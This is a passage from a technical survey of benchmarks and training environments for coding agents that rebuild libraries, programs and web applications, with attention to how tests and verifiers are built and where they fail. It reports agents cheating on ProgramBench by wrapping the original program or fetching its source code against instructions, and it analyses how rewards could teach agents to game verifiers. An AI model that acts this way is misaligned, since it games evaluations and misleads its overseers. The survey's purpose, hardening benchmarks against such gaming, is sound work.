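This requirement can't detect a detail missing from the specification, because the original code passes the tests whatever the specification says. It also doesn't show that the tests reject wrong code. If the paging library had only the 20-item test, the task would be valid, but a function that always returned two pages would pass. Yang and colleagues look for such gaps by running their tests on deliberately faulty versions of the code. Builders can also generate more tests by running the original program, as ProgramBench does.

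RepoFactory gives each task an overall value:

Q = A × C × S

A is 1 if the task satisfies the validity rule and 0 otherwise. C measures coupling, or how much the library's functions depend on one another:

C = R ÷ N²

N is the number of functions. R is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. In the six-function paging library, `range_label` reaches every function except `split_items`, which makes five pairs. The other functions add ten, so R is 15 and C is 15 ÷ 36, or 0.42.

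S measures scope, based on the size of the library and the number of outside packages it uses directly:

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + dependencies) − 2

Suppose a larger library has 100 functions, 1,500 reachable pairs, 4,200 lines of code and five dependencies:

- C = 1,500 ÷ 100² = 0.15
- S = 3.62 + 0.78 − 2 = 2.40
- Q = 1 × 0.15 × 2.40 = 0.36

Multiplying the terms discourages padding. If someone doubled this library by adding 100 functions that make no calls and are never called, S would rise to 2.70, but C would fall to 1,600 ÷ 200², or 0.04, and Q would drop to 0.11.

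### Revising the library, the specification and the tests

RepoFactory improves a task in a loop of up to 12 rounds:

1. The software checks the validity rule. If the task fails, an agent reads the error report and repairs it.
2. Once the task is valid, the agent compares S with a minimum of 0.5 and C with a minimum of 0.01. It works on whichever is too low, or chooses one if both are high enough.
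3. The agent revises the original library, the specification and the tests together.
4. The software checks validity again and recalculates the scores. It keeps a valid revision only if the chosen score has risen, and otherwise restores the previous version.

No agent has to attempt the task during this process, so each round uses few resources compared with a full attempt to rebuild the library. Repairs also save many tasks that other pipelines would discard. In a sample of 500 repositories, 169 were valid without repairs, and 347 were valid after up to three repair steps.

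The rule for keeping revisions is weaker than the formula for Q. An agent trying to increase scope could add the 100 unrelated functions from the example, and the loop would keep them because S rose, even though Q fell by more than two-thirds. The minimum for C wouldn't stop this either, because 100 functions that never call one another have a C of exactly 0.01 (each function reaches itself).

Revising the library also weakens the link to real software. The developers' code and tests no longer provide independent evidence about the parts the agent has changed. If the agent misunderstands a new function, it may write the same mistake into the code, the specification and the test.

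Even so, tasks with larger scope do seem to be harder. Qwen3.8-Max fully solved 23.0% of the tasks in the fifth with the smallest scope and 13.4% in the fifth with the largest. The team also took 1,000 environments through the loop twice, once to raise scope and once to raise coupling, and trained models on 2,000 attempts from each of several rounds. Between rounds 3 and 12, the models' NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 30.2% to 32.9% for scope and to 32.5% for coupling, though not steadily. Those gains are small, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

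### What training on these tasks achieved

RepoFactory produced 10,159 environments, and Qwen3.8-Max attempted each task five times. The team kept only attempts that scored above 0.5 and showed no signs of cheating, which left 10,947 attempts from 5,577 environments. With that threshold, some of the retained libraries failed nearly half their tests. The team then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, to imitate the retained attempts through supervised fine-tuning.

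The table includes several stronger models and a version trained without the revision loop. NL2Repo-Bench measures the average share of tests passed. The three SWE-bench columns measure issue fixing, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures command-line work. All figures are percentages.

| Model | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
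| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 23.8 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 59.7 | 33.7 |
| Trained without the loop | 41.3 | 70.9 | 45.1 | 60.8 | 39.3 |
| Trained with the loop | 46.4 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 61.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, the teacher | 55.9 | 85.6 | 67.7 | Not reported | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.2 | 64.6 | Not reported | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 89.1 |

Training nearly doubled the NL2Repo-Bench score, but 17.5 of the 22.6 points gained came without the repair loop. The other 5.1 may come partly from having more tasks rather than better ones, since repairs make more tasks usable. The score rose from 36.5% with 3,000 environments to 46.4% with all 5,577.

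Training on DeNovoSWE's tasks raised the same model's score much less, from 23.5% to 27.1%. But DeNovoSWE used a different teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a different scaffold, so the gap between 27.1% and 46.4% doesn't show that RepoFactory's tasks are better.

### Does rebuilding libraries help with fixing bugs?

The trained model also improved by 1.3 to 6.8 points on all four benchmarks that don't involve rebuilding a library, which is evidence that the training transfers to other kinds of tasks.

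For comparison, RepoFactory had the same teacher attempt tasks from six existing collections, mostly issue fixes, and trained a separate copy of the same model on 11,000 attempts from each. These models scored between 22.6% and 25.2% on NL2Repo-Bench, about the same as before training, so the teacher's strength can't explain RepoFactory's advantage. But attempts at rebuilding a library may be longer, which would have given RepoFactory's model more text to learn from.

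Training on five of the six collections lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, even though they contain the same kind of task as that benchmark. The model may already have learned most of the skills these collections cover, or the training settings may have suited them badly. In either case, RepoFactory's lead over them on issue fixing is only weak evidence that rebuilding libraries is a better way to learn to fix bugs.

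Transfer in the other direction, from issue fixing to rebuilding libraries, seems to depend on the model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues report that training on issue fixes from Scale-SWE raised an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 4.3% to 18.3% on NL2Repo-Bench, and training on DeNovoSWE raised it to 23.0%. In the RepoFactory team's comparison, training on Scale-SWE raised the newer model only from 23.8% to 24.0%. Issue fixing may teach a weak model basic skills, such as tool use, that a stronger model already has.

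Other training experiments also suggest that building a library takes skills beyond those needed to fix a bug. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on simple exercises, such as finding a particular function or the code it depends on. The model's score rose by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 5.1 on the smaller set of Commit0 libraries. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) trained a model on a mix of issue fixes and whole projects invented by a language model. That model did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on larger collections of issue fixes, but better on Commit0.

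RepoFactory's results don't show how much of the benefit came from its tasks and how much came from imitating a good teacher. The teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, used assertions or file comparisons to check its work in 78.0% of the recorded attempts, a habit that would help on almost any coding task. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the tasks would work in reinforcement learning. The verifier only selected which attempts the model would imitate, so the model had no chance to discover other ways to raise its score. A model trained directly on the reward might write incorrect libraries that pass the verifier. RepoFactory's validity rule wouldn't have ruled these out, because it tries only the original library and an empty folder.

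## ProgramBench and rebuilding a program from its behavior

Commit0, NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo all have to specify for the agent which functions or commands the tests will use. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that specification with the original program. The agent gets the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It has to write source code and a build script that produce a program with the same behavior, and it can use any language and design.

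Suppose the paging library were a command-line program called `pages`, and the command `pages 25 10` printed 3. A hidden test would run the same command on the agent's version and compare the output. The test would not call `count_pages` or look for `labels.py`, so the naming problem would remain only for the commands and options that users type.

Running the original program also resolves most disputes about the specification. In the first example of a false reject, the test required an error message whose exact wording the task never gave. Here the agent can run `pages 25 0` and copy the message. It must also copy the program's mistakes, because Yang and colleagues count any consistent behavior as correct. They found it too subjective to separate meaningful behavior from accidents of the implementation. For example, the eighth decimal place may be vital in a program that tracks satellites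 but irrelevant in another program.

But the agent still has to think of the right command. Suppose `pages` adds a comma to numbers above 999 and the documentation doesn't mention it. An agent that tries only short lists will never see the comma, but the test writer can find it in the source code. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. The tests could still give documented commands unusual inputs, such as a very long list.

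### Sealing off the source code

The tasks come from open-source projects, mostly in Rust, Go, C and C++. The projects range from a 212-line tool to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter, with a median of 8,635 lines. For each project, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled the program and collected its documentation.

At first the team deleted the source code from the container in which the agent had compiled the program. The cleanup often missed caches and build folders, the same kind of leftovers *Maco-RL* describes. The team now copies only the compiled program into a fresh container. File permissions stop the agent from reading the program, which rules out tools that turn compiled code back into source. Some agents in early trials submitted a wrapper that ran the original program, so the benchmark software now deletes every copy of the original before scoring.

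### Tests written by probing the original

Most of these projects have tests of individual functions, which would be useless on a program with a different design. An agent therefore writes new tests, using the source code, documentation and existing tests as a guide. It runs the original program on chosen inputs and records the output, exit code or resulting files as the expected answer. It then checks which lines of the original these tests ran and writes more tests to cover the rest.

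A single request for a complete set of tests produced an average of 28 per program, and six narrower requests produced 52. With the coverage loop, the median program has 770 tests, and the benchmark has 248,853 in total. About a fifth of these are adapted from the projects' own tests.

Many generated tests check too little. A test that only requires `pages 25 10` to finish without an error would accept a program that prints nothing. One that looks for a "3" somewhere in the output would accept 13 or 30. Software flags such weak checks, along with those that accept any of several answers, and the agent revises them. A better test from the benchmark, for the compression tool zstd, compresses some data, confirms that zstd's integrity check passes, then changes one byte and requires the check to fail, so a program that always reports success would not pass.

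In the last step, the software drops every test that the original program doesn't pass consistently or that a dummy program passes. Flagging weak checks had already cut the average share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four strong models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same. A training reward based on the weaker tests would have given agents those points for behavior that the tests didn't properly check.

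The dummy test is a weak check, however. It doesn't show whether a test suite would catch a version of `pages` that rounds to the nearest whole number, which only an input such as 21 items would expose. Zero2Repo's method of trying deliberately faulty versions is better at finding such gaps.

In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original program's code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' tests. The comparison is fairer for the twelve projects that had tests of the whole program. The generated tests covered at least as much code as the developers' tests in six of these and fell more than ten percentage points short in four, including FFmpeg. As with upgrades, coverage doesn't measure how many mistakes either set of tests would catch.

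### From no solved tasks to a few

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested nine models in mini-SWE-agent, and none passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3% of the tasks). All the models did better on smaller command-line tools than on systems such as FFmpeg and PHP.

The all-or-nothing rule is even stricter here than in FeatureBench because each program has many more tests. The team did not test whether a person could pass them all, and only guesses that an average task would take days to months. First author John Yang told Snorkel AI in an interview that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out.

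Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task by May 12. It did so at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Later models have improved more on individual tests than on whole programs. In results published in October, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 in Claude Code passed an average of 57.7% of the tests, versus 50.9% for Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent, but it completed no program.

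In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presented a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI in which agents also rebuild programs without the source code. Scores have been much higher than on ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. MirrorCode's researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

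Part of the difference comes from the choice of programs. For an early version of MirrorCode, the developers handpicked programs that seemed feasible for a person to rebuild, while ProgramBench accepts nearly anything that compiles and runs offline. The runs also differ in length and cost. On ProgramBench, each run could last up to six hours, and the average cost with Opus 4.7 was $3.81 per task. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

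Agents submitted their ProgramBench work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so a longer time limit alone wouldn't have raised the scores. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all its code in one step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never went back to change a file. Like the agents on optimization tasks, it seems to have stopped well before it ran out of useful work.

### Another language, and everything in one file

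All these programs are public, so a model may remember parts of the source code. To make copying from memory harder, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but required models to write each program in a different language from the original. Both Opus models scored noticeably lower, which could mean they had relied on remembered code or were worse at the other languages. The three GPT models each gained 4.2 points, and the rest hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor judges of which language suits a task and their own abilities.

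The models' code looks quite different from the originals. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the human versions. Four models that the team examined more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original developers, and the models' functions were longer.

Yang and colleagues take this difference as evidence of weak software design. Some of it surely is, but the comparison exaggerates it because a solution that passes 75% of the tests may lack a quarter of the program's features. Python, the most common language in the main experiment, also generally needs fewer lines than C or Go, which many of the originals were written in.

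A program written as a single enormous file can pass the tests as easily as a well-organized one. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a version of `pages` that took a minute to count 25 items could pass if it finished within the time limit. Training on these tests alone would not reward an agent for writing maintainable code.

### Nine judges and no agreement on cheating

Agents normally work on ProgramBench without internet access. Yang and colleagues also ran four models with full internet access and an instruction not to cheat, then had nine language-model judges read each log. The judges were three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a task counted as cheating if at least five of the nine found a violation.

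The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the source code. Some cloned the project from GitHub, and others installed it with a package manager and read the downloaded files. When the team banned particular methods in earlier trials, the more capable models found other methods.

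For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. In one disputed case, involving the Rust program handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries it found on its machine, but not handlr's own code. Five of the nine judges called this cheating. In another case, it read the public documentation for a project's published package. Four judges objected, one too few to flag the task.

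The majority verdict may be more reliable than it looks from these disagreement rates. If the rates count every vote that wasn't unanimous, nine judges who each had an independent 5% chance of error would disagree on 37% of tasks, and the majority would almost always be right. But in the handlr vote, the judges interpreted the rule differently rather than making random errors, and adding more judges wouldn't settle that.

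A reward that depends on judging conduct can also encourage copying. Suppose an honest attempt passes half the tests and earns 0.5, while a copied program earns 1 if the judges miss it and 0 if they catch it. Copying then has the higher expected reward unless the judges catch at least half the copies. The incentive is stronger with an all-or-nothing reward, because honest attempts almost never solve a ProgramBench task. Even if the judges caught 95% of the copies, the other 5% would be nearly the only attempts to earn anything, and training would reinforce them.

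Scoring agents caught copying below those that fail honestly would help, but agents that read a library's documentation in good faith could receive the same penalty. Yang and colleagues block the internet altogether, which is simpler and more reliable. This excludes programs that need a connection, such as a client for playing chess online, but nobody has to decide whether an agent meant to cheat. Judges would still be useful for finding loopholes for the benchmark's builders to close.

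### ProgramGym and training on program rebuilding

In October, *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, turned this kind of task into 1,648 training environments. The team started with 30,459 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, leaving out those used in existing code benchmarks. It dropped many because they wouldn't build on Linux or needed a screen, and others because of cost, since each environment took about 83 million tokens to make.

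For each project, one agent writes a script that downloads everything the build needs and a second script that compiles the program offline. Other agents then divide the program into parts and write tests for each. Software sends a test back to them if it fails on the original program, gives inconsistent results, passes a dummy program or checks too little. The final 665,512 tests cover 73% of the code on average.

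DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 then attempted the tasks. The team selected attempts by how many tests they passed and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on them. MindForge, an earlier training system, didn't filter attempts by test results, so it could train a model to imitate programs that didn't work.

The team also built Program-Agent, a workflow with three stages. An analyst runs the original and writes down what it does. An implementer then writes the code from these notes, without access to the original. Finally, the analyst compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix. The last two stages can repeat up to five times. The table gives the results on ProgramBench.

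| Model | Scaffold | Average tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 34.87% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | Claude Code | 42.84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program-Agent | 55.71% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | Program-Agent | 56.25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Claude Code | 57.68% | 4.5% | 0% |
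| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Program-Agent | 58.97% | 5.0% | 0% |

Training raised the average by eight points in Claude Code, but the number of nearly complete programs fell from seven to three. With counts this small, the drop could be due to chance. It might also reflect the training material, since the team classed 1,492 of the 1,648 environments as easy, based mainly on code size.

The workflow helped the untrained Qwen model far more than training did, adding 21 points. With the workflow in place, training added only half a point. The workflow and training may mainly correct the same weakness, stopping before comparing the new program carefully with the old. The trained model also improved with more rounds, passing 43.5% of the tests after one, about the same as in Claude Code, and 54.1% after three. DeepSeek gained little from the workflow, possibly because it already checked its work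 more thoroughly.

Yang and colleagues see ProgramBench as a possible test for teams of agents, and cite Nicholas Carlini's February 2026 account of parallel Claude agents building a C compiler. One ProgramBench task is to rebuild tinycc, an existing C compiler. The agent can use tinycc as an oracle for any C program it writes, by compiling the program with both tinycc and its own version and comparing the results.

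Nobody has yet published a reinforcement learning run on ProgramGym's environments. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task remake of the benchmark, argues that such tasks suit reinforcement learning because hundreds of tests can reward partial progress. That would avoid the all-or-nothing problem, but the fairness of a reward based on the share of tests passed depends on the mix of tests. If 40 of 100 tests for `pages` checked the same error message, an agent could earn 40% of the reward by copying one line of text. The remake adds controls for duplicated tests, and a training set would need them even more, because an agent in training can learn which behavior earns the most reward for the least work.

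## Building whole applications, graded by browser agents and rubrics

An agent that rebuilds an existing program can run the original to see what its version should do. When a user asks for a new application in a sentence or two, there is no original to run and there are no existing tests to reuse. Ordinary tests are also hard to write in advance, because the agent chooses the pages, button labels and layout.

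Suppose a user asks for a website that lists their books, ten to a page, and lets them mark the ones they've lent out. One agent puts a "Lend" button beside each book, another adds a checkbox labeled "With a friend", and a third lets the user drag books onto a second shelf. All three do what the user wanted. This is the naming problem again, but benchmark builders can no longer solve it by publishing the interface, because they would have to design much of the application first.

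### Four ways to grade the book list

| Check | How it would grade the book list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed browser script | A program clicks the element called `lend-button` and looks for the word "Lent" | Rejects the checkbox and the second shelf, though both work |
| Browser agent | A model follows the instruction "mark a book as lent, reload the page and verify that the mark is still there" | The model may overlook the control or misuse it |
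| Screenshot judge | A model looks at pictures of the page and rates them | A picture can't show whether the button works |
| Rubric | A person or model marks criteria such as "each page lists ten books" one by one | Misses faults that nobody listed |

Benchmark builders often combine these methods, since a rubric still needs evidence from a person, a browser agent or some other source. Source code alone is poor evidence because it may contain every feature even when a broken button on the first page stops users from reaching the rest of the site.

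### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) grades applications with a browser agent that follows instructions written in advance. Its 100 applications range from a personal habit tracker to a company tool for approving purchases. For each application, GPT-5 drafted a specification and 6 to 23 workflows, which are sequences of user actions. Two product managers then edited the drafts and checked that the specification stated or clearly implied everything the workflows test.

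One specification describes Zeeter, a small social network. In one of its workflows, the tester signs up, writes a post, then signs up as a second member and follows the first. The tester checks that the post appears in the second member's feed, then signs back in as the first member and looks for a notification about the new follower. The instructions describe only what a user does and sees, so the coding agent can arrange the pages in any way.

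The agent has up to five hours to build each application, with a browser, a terminal and test versions of payment and email services. It must use React, a popular tool for building web interfaces, and a database service called Supabase, because the applications were otherwise too varied to test at scale. Scoring has four steps:

1. Software starts the application. If it doesn't start, every workflow fails.
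2. For each workflow, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens a fresh browser, carries out the substeps and marks each one as passed or failed.
3. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps pass.
4. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass. An application that passes seven of ten workflows scores 70%.

The 90% rule is meant to tolerate minor errors, but its effect depends on the length of the workflow. In a workflow with fewer than ten substeps, one failed substep is enough to fail the whole workflow, since eight out of nine is only 89%. The follower workflow has 11 substeps, so it can fail one and still pass, even if the failed substep is the notification. Another Zeeter workflow tests sorting by "Trending" in ten substeps, but only the last checks the resulting order, so the workflow could pass even if the Trending button did nothing. Making the decisive substeps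 mandatory, as SWE Atlas does with some rubric items, would prevent this.

### Applications that work or fail outright

The table gives some of the March 2026 results, averaged over the 50 applications in the test set.

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Minutes per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 83 |
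| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% | $4.15 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | $3.83 | 20 |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% | $2.20 | 51 |

The top two scores each have a standard error of more than four points, so the order of those two models could be due to chance. Larger gaps are informative. For example, MiniMax M2.5 trails Opus 4.6 by 42.7 points on this benchmark, compared with 2.8 points on SWE-bench.

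Better models differ from worse ones mainly in having fewer applications that score zero. Among the five best models, 12.8% of applications scored zero, compared with 73.2% among the five worst. Many of these applications probably scored zero because of a single early fault. For example, every published Zeeter workflow includes signing up, so a broken sign-up form would make them all fail. In applications that started, missing features accounted for 46.7% of failed workflows, and problems with logins or user roles for 20.4%.

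Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application, while GPT-5.2-Codex made only 9.4. The correlation doesn't prove that testing raised scores, since stronger models may simply test more. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a different task, in which agents search existing web applications for unreported bugs. Removing the instruction to test in a browser lowered GLM 5.3's pass rate from 43.5% to 31.5%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 42.0% to 39.5%.

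### How far the tester agrees with people

To check the browser agent, Tran and colleagues had two reviewers per application carry out the same 1,401 substeps by hand across 18 applications. The reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps. The agent's results matched theirs on 86.4% of substeps with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 86.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

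GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%, worse than a coin toss, so a model that builds applications well can still be very poor at testing them. Random mistakes wouldn't produce such a low figure, so the model must have leaned heavily toward one verdict. It cost $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, so it may have stopped early and marked the remaining substeps as failed, though the published agreement rates can't confirm this.

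Even a good tester's mistakes add up, as with the judge in SWE Atlas. Here they matter most in short workflows, which allow no failed substeps. If the tester had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each substep, a perfect application would pass a six-step workflow only 74% of the time, but it would pass a ten-step workflow, which allows one failure, 91% of the time.

Sonnet 4.5 was fairly consistent when it tested the same applications five times, with standard errors between one and three percentage points. That doesn't show its results were accurate, because it could make the same mistake every time. The benchmark also leaves out visual design, security and the quality of the code.

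### MiniMax's rubrics as a training reward

MiniMax uses this kind of grading to train its models. Its specialists in web, server, Android and iOS development help write the requests and the rubrics, work that the company says it can't fully automate. An agent deploys each application in a sealed environment, operates it with the browser-control tool Playwright, and scores it against the rubric.

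The experts also write good practices into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the request. MiniMax can leave these instructions out of the resulting training examples, so the model learns to follow the practices without being told.

VIBE, the company's own benchmark for building applications, uses a verifier that scores three things:

- **Execution:** whether the code compiles and runs. The book list would have to start.
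- **Interaction:** whether the application behaves correctly in use. The agent might mark a book as lent and look for it on the second page.
- **Appearance:** whether the result looks good. MiniMax limits this to standards on which different raters tend to agree.

MiniMax reports that M2.1 did substantially better on VIBE than M2. This is weak evidence that M2.1 builds better applications, because MiniMax trained it with a similar verifier and may partly have taught it to produce what such verifiers score highly.

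MiniMax's account doesn't explain how the three scores are combined, which would matter in training. If they counted equally, an app with an attractive book list and a Lend button that doesn't work could earn two-thirds of the reward. Giving no credit for appearance until the main function works would remove the incentive to build such an app. The interaction check must also verify more than on-screen messages, because an agent could learn to display "Saved" without saving anything. One Zeeter workflow guards against this by checking for a success message after a profile change, then opening the public profile to see whether the change appears.

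Training with a browser agent can also be expensive. At $1.48 per workflow with Sonnet 4.6, testing one Vibe Code Bench application would cost about $14, which is more than it cost to build one with GPT-5.3-Codex. Comparing eight attempts at the same request would cost about $112 in testing alone.

### When the tester misses a feature

If the tester reports that the book list has no second page, the agent may never have built one, or the tester may have missed a small arrow at the bottom. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce this confusion by recording how much of the application's code the tester has run.

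Their software adds a counter to every JavaScript statement before the tester explores the application. If three actions in a row run no new code, a second model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. For the book list, it might suggest looking for a way to reach the next page. The tester can take up to 100 steps and isn't given the grading criteria. Another agent later searches the recorded pages, actions and screenshots, and marks a criterion as met only if it finds evidence from the running application.

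Coverage guidance helped modestly. On 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5, it raised the median share of functions run from 91.9% to 94.3%. The number of applications below 90% coverage fell from 139 to 99, but the number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. Most of the applications below 70% had faults that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the opening page, so better hints wouldn't have helped.

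A tester that runs the code may also see a fault without recognizing it. Yao and colleagues found that agents reached the feature with the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behavior in only 50.0%. In Focalboard, a project-planning tool, a board shared with a colleague didn't appear in the colleague's sidebar. All four agents whose runs the team inspected saw the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. Claude Opus 5 decided that the behavior was intended because the existing tests expected it. This is a reason to give a later judge specific criteria instead of relying on what the explorer noticed.

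WebCraftBench contains 369 real requests and 5,088 criteria. Half of the requests are no longer than 105 characters, and 63.4% are not fully specified. The best models meet nearly all the functional criteria (97.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 96.7% for Claude Opus 5). Most of the requests are for applications that are much smaller than those in Vibe Code Bench and need no server or database, so the higher scores don't mean that models can build any application reliably.

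The benchmark's overall score agreed with human preferences in 85.3% of 197 pairs of applications. Agreement fell to 73.8% when the two applications' scores were very close, while the 50 pairs with the largest gaps included only one disagreement. In that pair, the person preferred a polished Sudoku game that crashed once play began, but the benchmark gave a higher score to a plainer one that worked. Training on human preferences alone could therefore sometimes reward polish over function.

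Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash changed the order of only 6 of the 136 pairs of models, but it raised the average usability score from 60.1 to 75.7. A reward that requires a fixed score, such as 70, could therefore become much easier to earn under a different judge. A reward based on comparing attempts with one another would be less sensitive to such a shift.

### A single judgment or a list of checks

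If a rubric for the book list has ten equally weighted criteria, a list that loses every book on reload and a list with an ugly heading could each fail one criterion and score 90%. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues for an overall judgment instead of a sum of equal items, because a model can then weigh how serious each fault is.

The evaluator, Cookie, first rates the page by its appearance and structure. An agent then explores the application without a checklist while the software records video and sound. A judge waits until the session ends before giving one score for functionality and one for aesthetics. In a test with a Super Mario game, the first stage gave a functionality score of 8.0 because all the features seemed to be present. Playing the game showed that Mario couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap, and the final score was 7.0.

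The video showed a fault that a screenshot would have missed, but the example also weakens the case for overall scores, because a game that nobody can play past the first gap lost only one point. With a list of disqualifying faults, like the one in FrontierCode, a grader could have treated this as a serious failure.

On 132 requests, Cookie matched human preferences in 61.6% of comparisons. Agreement fell to 40.6% when the judge scored each step during the session instead of at the end, so waiting to score seems worthwhile. Yang and colleagues didn't run a version of Cookie with a checklist, so the experiment doesn't test their main argument. Comparing Cookie's result with WebCraftBench's 85.3% doesn't settle that argument either, because the applications and the methods of comparison were different.

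The verifier caused some failures that had nothing to do with the applications. All 856 installation failures for plain HTML pages were verifier timeouts, and 79% of those for React applications came from the verifier's setup, such as two programs trying to use the same network port. As with container crashes, a training system should drop these attempts instead of scoring them as zero.

*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criteria for every model that answers a request but adapts the checks to each application. The tester examines the finished page and turns each criterion into actions that fit it, so it might click a Lend button in one book list and drag a book to another shelf in the next. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 85.7% of the time across 70 projects.

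This avoids rejecting an unusual design, but an application loses all the points for a criterion if any check for that criterion fails. An application with more buttons may get more checks, and so more chances to fail. An agent trained on this score might learn to build as few controls as possible.

LiveEvalBench uses three evaluators to grade each project, covering installation, code and use in the browser. When a single evaluator did everything, it gave 21 of the 70 projects zero and the other 49 full marks. Using three spread the scores out, but they were still noisy. On a 90-point scale, scores for the same project had an average standard deviation of 23.8 points, which fell to 17.6 when repeated evaluations were combined. The best and worst of the 11 models were only 16.1 points apart. Averaging over 100 requests can make such a ranking meaningful, but a reward for a single application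 would depend heavily on noise in the evaluation.

### Testing the tester on known faults

Yao and colleagues measured how often their browser verifier was too lenient and how often it was too strict, which agreement with people doesn't show. They ran it on applications whose condition they already knew. They took 200 real bug fixes from 200 open-source web applications and wrote two tests for each. The target test repeats the actions that reveal the bug, and the preservation test checks that nearby features still work. These are the browser versions of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

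They ran both tests three times on the broken and the fixed version of every application. The table gives the results for the cheapest verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex.

| Version | Target test passed | Correct result | Preservation test passed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.2% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Fixed | 99.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

On the target tests, the verifier wrongly accepted a broken application about once in 600 runs and wrongly rejected a fixed one about as often. It cost $0.16 per task, compared with $3.84 for Claude Sonnet 5 with a different browser tool, which was about as accurate. Good testing therefore doesn't have to be as expensive as it was in Vibe Code Bench.

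Much of this accuracy comes from the instructions. For Focalboard, they give the exact button labels, the passwords to type and the part of the sidebar to inspect. If the tester can't log in, it reports a setup problem instead of failing the application. Test writers can be this precise only because the application already exists. In a newly built application, they can't know the labels, and a failed login may be the agent's own mistake. The measurement also covers only the broken version and the developers' fix, so the verifier might do worse on an agent's partial repair.

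Builders could still apply the method to new applications by taking a few that work and breaking them in known ways. In the book list, they could make the Lend button's mark disappear after a reload, or hide the last five of 25 books. They could then run the tester on working and broken versions of all three designs (the button, the checkbox and the second shelf) and count its mistakes on each.

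## Writing tests, rewarded by the bugs they catch

SWEeper-Bench checked its browser tester by running it on broken and fixed versions of the same application. An agent that writes tests can be graded the same way, by running its tests on versions of the code known to be correct or faulty. This reverses the setup of a bug-fixing task, which uses trusted tests to grade the agent's code. MiniMax can use this reversal to turn a bug fix into a test-writing task.

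### One function and three rewards

Suppose the paging library shows links to other pages only when a list doesn't fit on one page:

```python
def needs_links(n, size):
    if n > size:
        return True
    return False
```

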